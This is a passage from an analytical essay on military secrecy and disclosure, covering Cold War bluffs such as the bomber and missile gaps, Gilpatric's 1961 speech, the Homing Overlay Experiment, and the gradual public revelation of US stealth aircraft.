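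A better test would use cases that Green and Long had not studied when they formed the theory. Researchers would rate uniqueness and responsiveness from documents written before each decision, without knowing what the government decided. They would look especially for cases that contradict the theory, such as a government that hid a replaceable weapon from a slow rival for decades. Officials keep many such secrets out of habit, and successful secrets are the hardest for historians to find, so governments probably reveal their capabilities less often than the known cases suggest.

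David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised a different problem in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long. They object that revealing a capability can help the technology spread. A rival who sees a new weapon may copy it as well as counter it, and other countries that are watching may copy it too. A state that reveals a weapon to one slow rival could therefore end up facing several quicker rivals that have it.

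Green and Long, who replied in the same exchange, could answer that a careful government would include these other countries when it judges responsiveness. That answer covers countries that might counter the weapon, but not the separate danger of copying. A copy could threaten the owner's forces even if the original still worked perfectly.

We can learn little about this danger from the submarine case, because the United States was unusually well protected from it. In 1964 Congressman Robert Sikes asked Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper whether good submarine hunting would also endanger America's own Polaris missile submarines. Hooper replied that the situation was "not symmetrical", because geography greatly favoured the United States. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters that the Americans and their allies could watch. American submarines had easier access to the open ocean and were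 also much quieter. The Soviet Union could have copied SOSUS exactly and still gained far less from it.

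## Ways of showing a weapon, and how rivals tell proof from bluff

A government that decides to reveal a weapon also has to choose how, and the more convincing methods usually give away more information. The US Navy used both a published article and large exercises at sea to threaten Soviet missile submarines. Soviet observers had better reason to believe the exercises, which, unlike an article, required a real fleet.

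The American strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an article from the early 1950s, pointed out that nineteenth-century governments hid their troop movements in wartime but hardly ever their weapon designs. Private companies made most weapons at the time and wanted foreign customers. When the German company Krupp developed powerful new steel guns in the 1870s, it invited artillery experts from all the main powers to the government's testing ground. This openness was fading by 1906, when Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought* under security restrictions, and by 1914 strict secrecy was universal. Brodie thought governments had adopted both openness and secrecy without much reflection.

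He also doubts the story that secrecy ruined the *mitrailleuse*, the French machine gun of 1870. By his account, a Belgian had designed it, and officers from several armies, including Prussia's, had inspected it in Brussels. The French were probably hiding how many they were building and how heavily they meant to rely on them, rather than the gun itself. Their own troops may still have had too little practice with it.

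### What each method proves and gives away

The easiest way to reveal a weapon is to announce it in a speech. In March 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons using computer animation, and Mahnken notes that President Trump has several times mentioned a previously undisclosed "super duper missile". Because these announcements gave little technical detail, they didn't help foreign engineers much, but they also didn't prove much.

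A parade proves that an object exists and lets foreign analysts measure it, but they can't see whether it works or whether the casing is empty. At a Moscow parade soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the only new item was a missile about 50 feet long, according to Time's *Rumblings in the Realm*. Observers could estimate its length, but the parade didn't show whether a submerged submarine could fire it, as the Soviets claimed.

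A flypast at least proves that the aircraft can fly, but it reveals little about range, electronics or how many more there are. China showed slightly more at the 2018 Zhuhai air show, where its J-20 stealth fighter displayed the missiles it carries. China also exhibited a mock-up of the CH-7 combat drone there, which proves only that its developer has a design in mind.

Leaks can be persuasive because people tend to trust information they think they were not supposed to see. In 2015 Russian television, supposedly by accident, broadcast a drawing of a giant nuclear torpedo called Status-6 while covering a meeting between Putin and his commanders. A drawing reveals very little, and the government can call it a mistake if the reaction is bad. But a rival who has seen several such leaks will stop believing they are accidental.

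States can also display weapons where foreign satellites will see them. China's missile ranges contain realistic mock-ups of American bases in Japan, including the Kadena air base and the Yokosuka naval base, which leave little doubt that the missiles are meant to strike such bases. If China fires at the mock-ups, the craters will also show foreign analysts how accurate the missiles are.

Unlike a parade, an exercise shows that crews can use a weapon, but it also exposes their tactics. Even so, rivals often draw the wrong conclusions from exercises. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, each side in the Cold War watched the other's nuclear exercises and misjudged its capabilities and intentions.

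A test is the best proof short of war, because a rival can track it with its own instruments. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, China held missile tests and live-fire exercises less than 100 miles from Taiwan's shore. Anyone with a suitable radar could check where the missiles went and also record how they flew. Using a weapon in war proves the most, but may leave the enemy with wreckage to study. Russian media reported that Russia had obtained two American Tomahawk cruise missiles fired in Syria and would study them to improve its electronic defences.

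Finally, a state can reveal its strength privately. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Carter's 2021 essay on Chinese signalling, describes how China feared an American and Taiwanese invasion in 1962 and moved troops to the Taiwan Strait without announcing it. China expected American and Taiwanese intelligence to notice. A private warning lets the rival back down without public humiliation, and it also left China's leaders free to back down without angering nationalists at home. But private signals can fail badly if the rival's intelligence service doesn't find the troops or understand why they are there, as with China's hidden army in Korea in 1950.

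### When strength needs a demonstration

Many scholars have assumed that states display weapons for prestige or to show that they are willing to fight. Montgomery (2019), in *Signals of strength*, argues that a state may also have to demonstrate a capability before enemies fear it or allies rely on it, because military power is hard to judge from outside. For example, an enemy may be sure that a government would use its missile interceptors but doubt that they can hit their targets.

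If Montgomery is right, demonstrations should matter most for new and complicated weapons. A rival that knows how well a tank performs can estimate the strength of a tank force by counting tanks, but it cannot do this with jamming systems that have never been used against its radios. Demonstrations should also matter more when the rival doubts the owner's ability than when it doubts the owner's will, since a successful test does little to prove that a government would risk a war.

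Brodie tried to work out which weapons a state should show. He advised against showing simple devices that an enemy can quickly counter, such as the chlorine gas that Germany released from cylinders in the First World War. These work mainly through surprise and do not make their owner look technically advanced. The atomic bomb and the long-range rocket were much better candidates, because they greatly increased their owner's power and nobody could easily counter them. His concern with how easily an enemy can counter a weapon is close to Green and Long's later idea of responsiveness.

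Brodie allowed a few exceptions. If an enemy is relying on one branch of its forces for a quick victory, revealing even a device it could counter within months might make it postpone the attack. Britain could in theory have revealed its search radar to reduce Hermann Göring's confidence in the German air force. Brodie thought Britain was right not to, because radar alone would not have impressed the Germans enough to prevent war.

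He also argued that as a weapon moves from prototype to large numbers, it becomes more impressive and revealing it has less of a downside. A prototype might never enter service, and it is the easiest to hide. Once thousands of people are flying or repairing an aircraft, the secret may not last much longer anyway.

In Brodie's view, the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. Once a rival knows a weapon exists, he gains little from further publicity unless he gets blueprints, production methods or an actual weapon. Officials often failed to see this. In 1943, for example, US Navy censors let Brodie mention radar in one printing of a book and then made him remove the mention from the next, although Germany and Japan were already using radar. His rule fits clandestine capabilities, such as a broken code, less well.

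How much a weapon frightens a rival also depends on what that rival already fears. Brodie expected a fast, long-range American bomber to worry Soviet leaders far more than a nuclear-powered submarine, which they could hope to copy and would find more useful than the Americans would. His judgement was reasonable at the time, but within about ten years, American submarines that the Soviet navy could not find were carrying nuclear missiles.

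### Why a boast proves so little

A state can claim to have a working weapon whether or not it has one. To a rival, that claim or any other display is evidence of a real weapon only to the extent that a state with the weapon is more likely to make it than a state that is bluffing.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the weapon is real. If a bluffer is just as likely as an owner to boast about it, a boast should leave the rival's estimate at 25 per cent. If an owner is twice as likely as a bluffer to parade the weapon, a parade should raise the estimate from 25 to 40 per cent. If an owner is twenty times as likely as a bluffer to carry out a successful test that the rival can follow on his own radar, the test should raise it from 25 to 87 per cent.

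The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a dull radar track can persuade an analyst more than a spectacular parade, because the parade is easier to fake.

A rival may also believe an announcement from someone with no reason to exaggerate. President Truman revealed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and Brodie thought the Soviet Union lost none of the test's impact by leaving the announcement to him. Few people could suspect an American president of inventing a Soviet success, so the Soviet Union may have gained politically from the test even though it had not announced it.

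### Soviet bombers and missiles that were not there

At the 1955 Aviation Day display, the Soviet air force flew its M-4 Bison bombers over Moscow. It had only a few of these long-range aircraft, and Mahnken writes that it arranged the flypast to make the fleet look much larger. In the usual account, the same bombers circled out of sight and flew past again.

The trick worked because American analysts had little other information. According to Weapons and Warfare, a commission set up in 1953 found that the best available information on Soviet factories and bases came from German maps from the Second World War, which covered only the area west of the Urals. US Air Force estimates of future Soviet bomber strength rose steeply, and Americans began to talk of a "bomber gap". In 1956 Congress voted more money for B-52 bombers than President Eisenhower had asked for. American U-2 spy planes began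 photographing Soviet airfields that summer and found far fewer bombers than the Air Force had predicted.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then did something similar with missiles. After the rocket tests and satellite launches of 1957, he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, later recalled asking him how he could say that when the country had only two or three. By Sergei's account, Khrushchev replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it, since that would prevent an attack.

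This bluff was more effective than a pure invention because half of it was true. A test can prove that a state has built one missile, but not how many it has. When Soviet missile tests paused, the US Air Force concluded that testing had finished and full production was starting. The CIA correctly disagreed. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, which may have made the alarming explanation more attractive.

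John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that Eisenhower had allowed a "missile gap" to open. In January 1961, Eisenhower said in his last State of the Union message that the bomber gap had always been "a fiction" and that the missile gap appeared to be one too. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

Khrushchev may have gained some security from the bluff while it lasted, but it frightened a much richer country into building real weapons. Kennedy's Pentagon knew that the missile gap was false but continued the American build-up, settling on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had first wanted several thousand, and Roswell Gilpatric, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, remembered months of argument over reducing the number.

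Western analysts eventually noticed that Soviet claims of superiority seemed to vary inversely with actual Soviet strength, an observation recorded in a paper held by the Reagan Library. A rival who sees this pattern can treat boasting as a sign of weakness, but then true claims of strength will not deter him either.

### Gilpatric's speech of October 1961

Kennedy's officials learned soon after taking office that the missile gap favoured the United States. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told reporters this at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had just campaigned on the opposite claim. Gilpatric told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that he, McNamara and fellow official Paul Nitze then began to "get the word out" in a series of statements. They wanted to reassure allies and, after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, to show Khrushchev that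 they did not feel weak.

The series ended with Gilpatric's speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961. The Berlin Wall was two months old, and Khrushchev was trying to push Western troops out of the city. Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. His most striking claim, which Time's *Our Real Strength* printed in full, was that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could by striking first.

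This was an unusual revelation. The American bombers were no secret, and Khrushchev already knew that he had very few missiles, but he now learned that Kennedy knew about the shortage too. Mahnken treats disclosing such knowledge as a problem parallel to revealing a weapon, since it may help the rival hide or repair the weakness.

Gilpatric's speech was also unusually easy for Soviet leaders, its main audience, to check against their own records. If he was right, American intelligence had to be very good. He did not explain how Washington knew, saying only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts, according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*. The best new evidence came from reconnaissance satellites, which had begun returning photographs in August 1960.

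The administration then gave its NATO allies more detailed briefings. In a letter on Columbia University letterhead, held by the National Library of Medicine, a writer who refers to the American government as "we" claims that officials knew Soviet agents had penetrated some of these allies. Weapons and Warfare adds that the briefings included pictures and that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was almost certain to hear of them. If so, Washington was using Soviet spies to reach Moscow without showing the public the evidence, and Moscow would trust the spies' reports more than a speech.

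Gilpatric described the speech in an interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986). Kennedy read the speech in advance, his national security adviser wrote parts of it, and the Secretary of State made changes. It was meant to convince Moscow that the United States was ready for any threat around Berlin, and to persuade the allies to build up their conventional forces so that NATO would have choices besides nuclear war in a crisis. Gilpatric thought it made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. He was judging his own work, though from first-hand knowledge.

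Moscow answered within two days. The Communist Party, which was holding a congress, brought forward a speech by the defence minister, Marshal Malinovsky, to 23 October. He called Gilpatric's speech "petty" and told the delegates that the threat did not frighten them.

On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. The Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* recounts that Khrushchev had already announced the test to the same congress. He did so on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the test was not planned as a reply to him. Khrushchev also said that he had a 100-megaton bomb but would not test it, because it might break all the windows. The 50-megaton test proved that Soviet scientists could make enormous explosions, but not that the Soviet Union had enough missiles, which was the weakness Gilpatric had exposed. Time reported that Khrushchev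 tried to address this weakness at a trade union meeting in Moscow by saying that he could easily convert the rockets that had put two men into orbit.

The speech had little clear effect on the Berlin crisis. On 17 October, before it was given, Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline for a settlement. Less than a week after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the city. Khrushchev never forced the Western troops out, and knowing that his bluff had failed may have made him more careful, but he had also backed away from earlier Berlin deadlines.

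In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and some historians think Gilpatric's speech helped cause this. Lecture notes from UC San Diego place the speech among the events leading up to the decision, and say that Khrushchev attributed American firmness over Berlin to American military superiority. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but many shorter-range ones that could reach American cities from Cuba. The speech may also have frightened Soviet planners, because if the Americans could count the few unprotected Soviet missile sites, they could presumably find and destroy them.

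The speech may not be to blame, since the imbalance would have existed without it. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from another American-backed invasion, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. He decided to put missiles in Cuba in the spring of 1962, about half a year after the speech. American leaders disagreed about how much those missiles helped him. Prologue Magazine reports that McNamara thought they changed the strategic balance "not at all", while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they did change it.

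The speech probably did make things worse. As long as Americans believed in his missiles, Khrushchev could get some of the benefit of a large force without paying for one. Once the speech exposed the bluff in October 1961, he had to accept inferiority, build missiles at great expense or find a shortcut, as he did in Cuba. A government that exposes a bluff should expect the bluffer to look for real strength. Kennedy could hardly have left the bluff alone for ever, but he might have exposed it only through the private briefings. That would have humiliated Khrushchev less, but it would have done little for the allied publics Kennedy also wanted to reassure.

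### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Twenty years later American officials planned a bluff of their own. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army tested interceptors designed to home in on the heat of a dummy nuclear warhead in space and destroy it by collision. In four tests over the Pacific in 1983 and 1984, the first three interceptors missed, and the fourth hit its target on 10 June 1984. By then Reagan had announced his plan for a missile shield, and Soviet analysts were looking for signs that it might work.

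In August 1993 the New York Times reported, citing former officials, that the Pentagon had rigged the fourth test. One of them said the target carried a radio beacon for the interceptor to follow. They also claimed the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. Defense Secretary Les Aspin ordered an inquiry, and the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published its own findings in July 1994.

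The auditors did find a different deception plan. The target was to carry explosives that would go off if the interceptor passed close by without hitting it, so that Soviet sensors would record what looked like a successful interception. In the early tests the interceptor missed by too much for this to be believable, and the Army dropped the plan before the fourth test.

The records indicated that the fourth interceptor did hit the target, using its own heat sensor and no beacon. But engineers had made the target easier to find by heating it before launch and turning it side-on to the interceptor, which more than doubled the heat signal. The auditors considered this reasonable for an experiment, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about it. A real hit had therefore made the interceptor look better than it was. Soviet radar could have confirmed the hit, but the Soviets had no easy way to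 learn how warm the target had been.

Nobody has shown that this test changed Soviet policy. The claim about Soviet spending comes from participants with an obvious interest in taking credit for winning the Cold War, and a plan that the Army never carried out cannot have caused much of that spending. Soviet leaders did take missile defence seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States confined its missile defence research to the laboratory. But Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had concluded that cheaper countermeasures could defeat a space-based shield. Soviet leaders also had plenty of other evidence of American skill. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese 2023) describes how Reagan's government openly demonstrated computer-guided weapons that threatened the Soviet advantage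 in numbers.

Mahnken suggests that the United States might sometimes hint at a capability that doesn't exist, to undermine an enemy's confidence. The Homing Overlay Experiment is a good reason for caution. Once a state has faked one test of a weapon, rivals can doubt its real ones, and a plan meant to fool Moscow may also mislead the legislators who fund the weapon.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

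A state can deceive rivals more safely by being truthful about what a weapon can do while lying about how it works. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked but fed it false information about why.

To deceive Soviet spies well, the Americans needed to know what the spies were looking for. In the early 1980s, France gave them documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell. The documents exposed most of the KGB's effort to collect Western technology, so American intelligence could then prepare false material to match Soviet requests. They may also have helped in 1986, when a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information on stealth.

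Much of this story comes from participants' accounts. One of the main planners of the deception, citing unclassified sources, claimed that the Pentagon had introduced misleading information about stealth, space defence and tactical aircraft. Green and Long call the operation "alleged" and infer that the false material contained enough truth to convince Moscow that stealth was real.

They also cite a 1988 CIA assessment, which concluded that what the Soviets had learned helped them anticipate American threats and possibly focus their research, but found no evidence of a working Soviet system for defeating stealth. That fits both a successful deception and the simpler explanation that stealth was very hard to counter and the Soviet Union was running short of money.

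A state risks much less by lying about how a real weapon works than by lying about whether it works. If Soviet analysts had discovered the explosives meant to blow up the target, they would have concluded that the interceptor did not work. But if they had discovered that the information about stealth was false, they would still have faced an aircraft their radar could hardly see, and would have lost only the time spent on the wrong countermeasures.

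### Russian and Chinese displays today

Russia has revealed some of its new weapons in stages. The torpedo that Russian television "leaked" in 2015 appeared in Putin's animated presentation in 2018. Russia named it Poseidon after the speech, and in October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. That month he also announced a long flight by Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the 2018 presentation. Norwegian intelligence confirmed the launch, which made it more believable than Putin's word alone, though one flight does not prove that the weapon is reliable or that Russia has more than a few. China long hid its new weapons to avoid alarming its rivals, but it now shows many of them in public. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. The Republic of Agora (2025)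 also counts seven major Chinese exercises in the Taiwan Strait, alongside a rapid expansion of China's nuclear, conventional, space and cyber forces. The exercises are probably better evidence of what China could do in a war over Taiwan, because they show ships, aircraft and missile units working together. Foreign analysts can count the missiles in a parade, but they can't see how many more China has or how well they fly.

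## Stealth aircraft from secret project to public display

The United States revealed its stealth aircraft gradually over more than twenty years. Reporters wrote about the research in 1975, the defence secretary announced the technology in 1980, the Air Force released a photograph of a fighter in 1988, and a Serbian missile crew shot one down in 1999. The years between these events make it possible to examine what a rival learned at each stage and how much it helped.

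Mahnken identifies five events in a weapon's life: the start of work on it, its unveiling, its deployment, its first use in combat, and its compromise, when a rival learns in detail what the weapon can do. In an ordinary American programme, the government unveils a weapon as soon as work begins. A classified programme may stay hidden for years, sometimes until after the weapon has retired. Tacit Blue, an experimental stealth aircraft for watching battlefields, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1996.

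The table gives the five dates for the F-117, the first aircraft that engineers designed around stealth.

| Stage | Date | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 1976 for the Have Blue test aircraft, November 1978 for the F-117 itself | From the press, that Lockheed was working on an aircraft radar could hardly see |
| Unveiling | August 1980 for the technology, November 1988 for the aircraft | In 1980, that the technology worked; in 1988, roughly what the aircraft looked like |
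| Deployment | October 1983 | From rumours, that a stealth fighter probably existed |
| First use | December 1989, in Panama | Very little, since Panama had no serious air defences |
| Compromise | March 1999, over Serbia | What the aircraft was made of, from the wreckage |

### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the small part that an aircraft reflects back. Engineers express the strength of this echo as a radar cross-section, the size of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. Designers can reduce it by shaping the aircraft so that most of the waves bounce away from the radar, as the F-117 does with flat, tilted panels and the B-2 bomber does with smooth curves. They can also use materials that absorb some of the waves. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) counted a programme as true stealth only if it combined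 shaping with absorbent materials.

Radar waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. An aircraft needs a very large reduction in its radar cross-section to get much closer undetected. If a radar can detect an ordinary bomber at 200 miles and the bomber flies toward it at ten miles a minute, the defenders have 20 minutes before it reaches the radar.

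| Cross-section | Detection range | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bomber | 200 miles | 20 minutes |
| 10 times smaller | 112 miles | 11 minutes |
| 100 times smaller | 63 miles | 6 minutes |
| 10,000 times smaller | 20 miles | 2 minutes |

CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union could make some existing aircraft 10 times harder to see on radar from the front by adding absorbent materials. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the American air-launched cruise missile had a radar cross-section about 100 times smaller than that of the B-1, a conventional bomber. To do much better, engineers had to design a new aircraft.

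A short detection range also opens gaps between radars. If radars 100 miles apart can each detect an aircraft 200 miles away, their coverage overlaps heavily, but if their range is only 20 miles, a pilot who knows where they are can fly between them. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, stressed that a stealth aircraft was not really invisible, because a radar could still detect it at close range. Brown added that by then it would be too late to intercept the aircraft.

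A Soviet engineer who knew all this might still not have known how to stop the aircraft. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* credits a Soviet scientist with the work behind the theory, and the CIA judged from published Soviet research that the Soviet Union and the United States understood it about equally well. But to design a defence, the engineer would need to know how strong the aircraft's radar echo was from each direction and at each frequency. His government would then have to build the new radars and install them across an enormous country.

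Stealth therefore does not fit well with Brodie's rule that a weapon's existence is often its most important secret. Soviet air defence commanders who learned that stealth aircraft existed knew only that they needed better radar, and they had always wanted better radar.

### A secret that began in the trade press

The Pentagon became interested in stealth after ground defences shot down many aircraft in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In 1974 an advisory board studied how NATO aircraft would fare against Soviet-built defences in Europe, and the Pentagon's research agency then paid for design studies. In April 1976 Lockheed won approval to build two small test aircraft under the name Have Blue. In test flights, a range of radars, including real Soviet equipment, could hardly detect them. Richelson (2013) has published documents showing that Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada,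 was central to this work.

The research was not very secret at first. In June 1975 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the government was paying three companies to develop a combat aircraft that could escape radar. Later articles mentioned the competition between Lockheed and Northrop, Lockheed's contract and the first test flights, but gave few details.

According to Perry, officials realised in the summer of 1977 how far they could take the technology. They increased spending on the underlying research tenfold and classified even the existence of the programme. By then Soviet readers of *Aviation Week* had known about it for two years. *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details* noted in 1980 that the 1979 edition of *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*, a standard reference book, had also discussed the Lockheed project in some detail.

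### The announcement of August 1980

On 22 August 1980 Brown told reporters that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully intercept, and that it had shown that the technology worked. According to the transcript, Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), a reporter said that newspapers had written about an invisible bomber in March 1979. Brown replied, "Then why are you all here?" His announcement was still news, because a defence secretary's statement that a technology has passed its tests is much better evidence than a press rumour.

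Perry then said that the government would still keep secret the techniques, how well each one worked, the characteristics of particular aircraft, and the budgets and dates. Brown even refused to name the companies involved, because that would tell Soviet spies where to look. Confirming the programme but withholding these details was sensible, since the Soviet Union already had good reason to think that it existed but would need the details to counter it.

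Brown said leaks had forced him to speak. A magazine, a newspaper and a television network had just reported on the programme, and he thought a denial would not be credible. The leaks were not surprising, since annual funding had grown about a hundredfold and in late spring Perry had extended access to more than a hundred members and officials of Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Armed Forces Journal, a military magazine, reported that Brown had hoped to keep the programme secret for at least another year. Mahnken adds that the F-117 was only about two years from deployment and would soon need budgets too large to hide.

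But there was also a presidential election in November. Carter had cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and Ronald Reagan was using the decision to portray him as weak on defence. An aircraft that could fly past Soviet radar was a good answer to that charge. Brown denied that this was the purpose of the announcement. He also said that stealth had not been a factor in cancelling the B-1, because nobody had begun to design a stealth bomber in 1977. Mahnken nevertheless includes the secret stealth work among the reasons for the cancellation, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* reports that Carter had heard about it after his election. There may have been no design in 1977, and the prospect of one may still have made the B-1 easier to give up.

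Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, told a House subcommittee that a senior Pentagon official had given him his story. He considered it "a directed leak for political purposes", according to *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move*. Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the Navy, testified that Pentagon and White House sources had told him Carter authorised leaks to prepare for a fuller disclosure. Carter denied that he or his staff had leaked anything, but said he had approved the news conference.

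The subcommittee published its findings as the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981). The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure* reported that the subcommittee found Brown had "damaged" national security. The subcommittee also noted that even the FBI could not rule out that officials had inspired the press stories.

Nobody has proved that officials arranged the leaks, but the timing is suspicious. If they did, the leaks can hardly excuse the announcement. In the same month, someone also leaked PD-59, the directive on targeting the Soviet leadership, and the leak startled even some officials who knew about the directive. The election probably decided when the government acknowledged stealth, although growing budgets would have forced it to do so within a few years.

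Republican Senator John Tower called the announcement "reckless grandstanding" because it implied that a stealth bomber would be ready in the 1980s. He was right about the date, since the B-2 did not fly until July 1989. William Van Cleave, Reagan's chief defence adviser, said that Brown had greatly exaggerated what the government knew about the technology's effectiveness. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane*, he also said that the disclosure had essentially ruined the programme's prospects, which turned out to be wrong.

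Congress wanted a new bomber in production by 1987, and some Democrats, including Senator John Glenn, suspected that Brown was using stealth as an excuse not to build one.

Brown did mention deterrence, saying that stealth would help keep the peace and that people who called the United States very weak were emboldening its enemies. But he also said he would have preferred to keep the secret as long as possible, so the announcement was not a deliberate revelation in Lewis's sense. In a 2021 article, Mahnken describes the unveiling of the F-117 and the B-2 as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. American officials did come to value those costs, but budgets, leaks and elections explain the timing better.

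### Keeping the aircraft hidden

The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983, at a new base in Nevada that cost $200 million. Reporters learned a surprising amount about it. *What You Don't See Is What You Get* (1986), a newspaper article, put the number of aircraft at 50 or more, and Lockheed eventually delivered 59. The public still had little idea of the aircraft's shape. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of an "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked almost nothing like it.

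The Air Force guarded the B-2 even more closely. Its official priorities for the programme were, in order, security, performance, schedule and cost. Northrop had to run separate computer networks, track every classified document and hire more cleared staff. Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the bomber's cost. Even so, the FBI discovered in 1981 that an engineer had sold the Soviet Union information about the B-2's radar, which was designed to be hard to detect.

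Congress also objected to paying for a bomber it could not discuss. The Los Angeles Times' *Lifting the Veil* reported in April 1986 that members demanded a detailed justification for the secrecy. Two months later, the Air Force released a fact sheet that included the total cost.

Secrecy would have become harder still once the bombers were flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stealth in the Nick of Time* (1986) pointed out that the Air Force might need hangars for all 132 planned B-2s to hide their shape from satellites. Someone outside a base could photograph them during daytime training, and ordinary air traffic radars might eventually record enough echoes for an analyst to work out what a B-2 looked like on radar.

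In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in response to an attack on a West Berlin discotheque. The Air Force nearly used the F-117, but Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, was reluctant to reveal that it existed. Instead, F-111 bombers flew a fourteen-hour mission from Britain. One was lost, and a bomb from another damaged the French embassy. Stealth might not have prevented the damage, because that crew had misidentified the landmark they were using to aim.

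Weinberger's caution makes sense if he feared a crash, since the Soviet Union might have obtained the wreckage from Libya. The United States lost a secret this way in 2011, when a stealthy helicopter crashed during the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Hiding the F-117's existence was a weaker reason, because newspapers had already reported so much about it. In Axelrod's terms, Weinberger saved the surprise for a more important occasion, but the government gave up much of it two years later without having used it in combat.

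The Air Force had planned to announce the F-117 fighter in early October 1988. It cancelled the event, apparently after Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the administration was revealing secrets five weeks before an election. The Los Angeles Times' *High Invisibility* reports that a Republican senator from Nevada had planned his own press conference to follow the announcement. The Pentagon revealed the F-117 on 10 November, just after the vote, and displayed the first B-2 on 22 November.

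### Combat and compromise

The F-117 flew a few missions in Panama in 1989. Its first serious test came in the Gulf War in January 1991, more than ten years after Brown's announcement and two years after the aircraft's unveiling. It attacked heavily defended targets in Baghdad, and Iraq did not shoot down any F-117s. Mahnken credits the aircraft's stealth and precision-guided bombs with much of the air campaign's effectiveness.

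So Iraq knew about the F-117 and still could not stop it. However, Iraq was much weaker than the Soviet Union and could not have designed its own new air defence system in the time it had. The war shows that Van Cleave was wrong about the programme's prospects, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened over Moscow.

Serbia did better in 1999, when one of its missile batteries shot down an F-117 northwest of Belgrade on the fourth night of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The battery fired several SA-3 missiles, a Soviet design from around 1960. Mahnken attributes the loss to luck, simple technology, Serbian adaptation to American tactics and poor planning by overconfident American forces. The Serbs reportedly gave pieces of the aircraft to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve Russian air defences.

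The countermeasure that finally worked was an old missile used with new tactics, and it brought down one aircraft. That aircraft might have survived if the Americans had varied their flights more. Even the wreckage did not end the F-117's useful life, as the United States kept flying the type until 2008.

### What the Soviet Union learned and built

The United States was in an unusually good position to predict the Soviet response. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, spied for the CIA from 1977 to 1985 and could report on what Soviet radar would be able to do. (At least one historian is sceptical of the usual account of his spying.)

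In February 1984 the CIA was certain the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s. It thought obvious American interest had probably led Soviet scientists to intensify their research in the early 1980s. Because a new system took about ten years to develop, the CIA judged that any Soviet stealth aircraft would probably not enter service until the 1990s. The analysts also warned that a Soviet programme could be well advanced before the CIA noticed it.

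The analysts therefore believed that news of stealth had encouraged the Soviet Union to copy it, the danger Allison and Herzog raised. Brown had considered this in 1980 and argued that a Soviet copy would do less harm because the Soviet Union depended far more on air defence than the United States did.

A year later the American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate, CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985). According to Mahnken, the agencies expected Soviet air defences to remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade, because Soviet sensors and computers were not good enough, the air defence network was too large and expensive to replace quickly, and Soviet engineers lacked advanced test ranges for measuring radar echoes. Computing was a particular weakness, and a CIA paper reprinted in Smith's *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* put Soviet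 supercomputers about ten years behind American ones.

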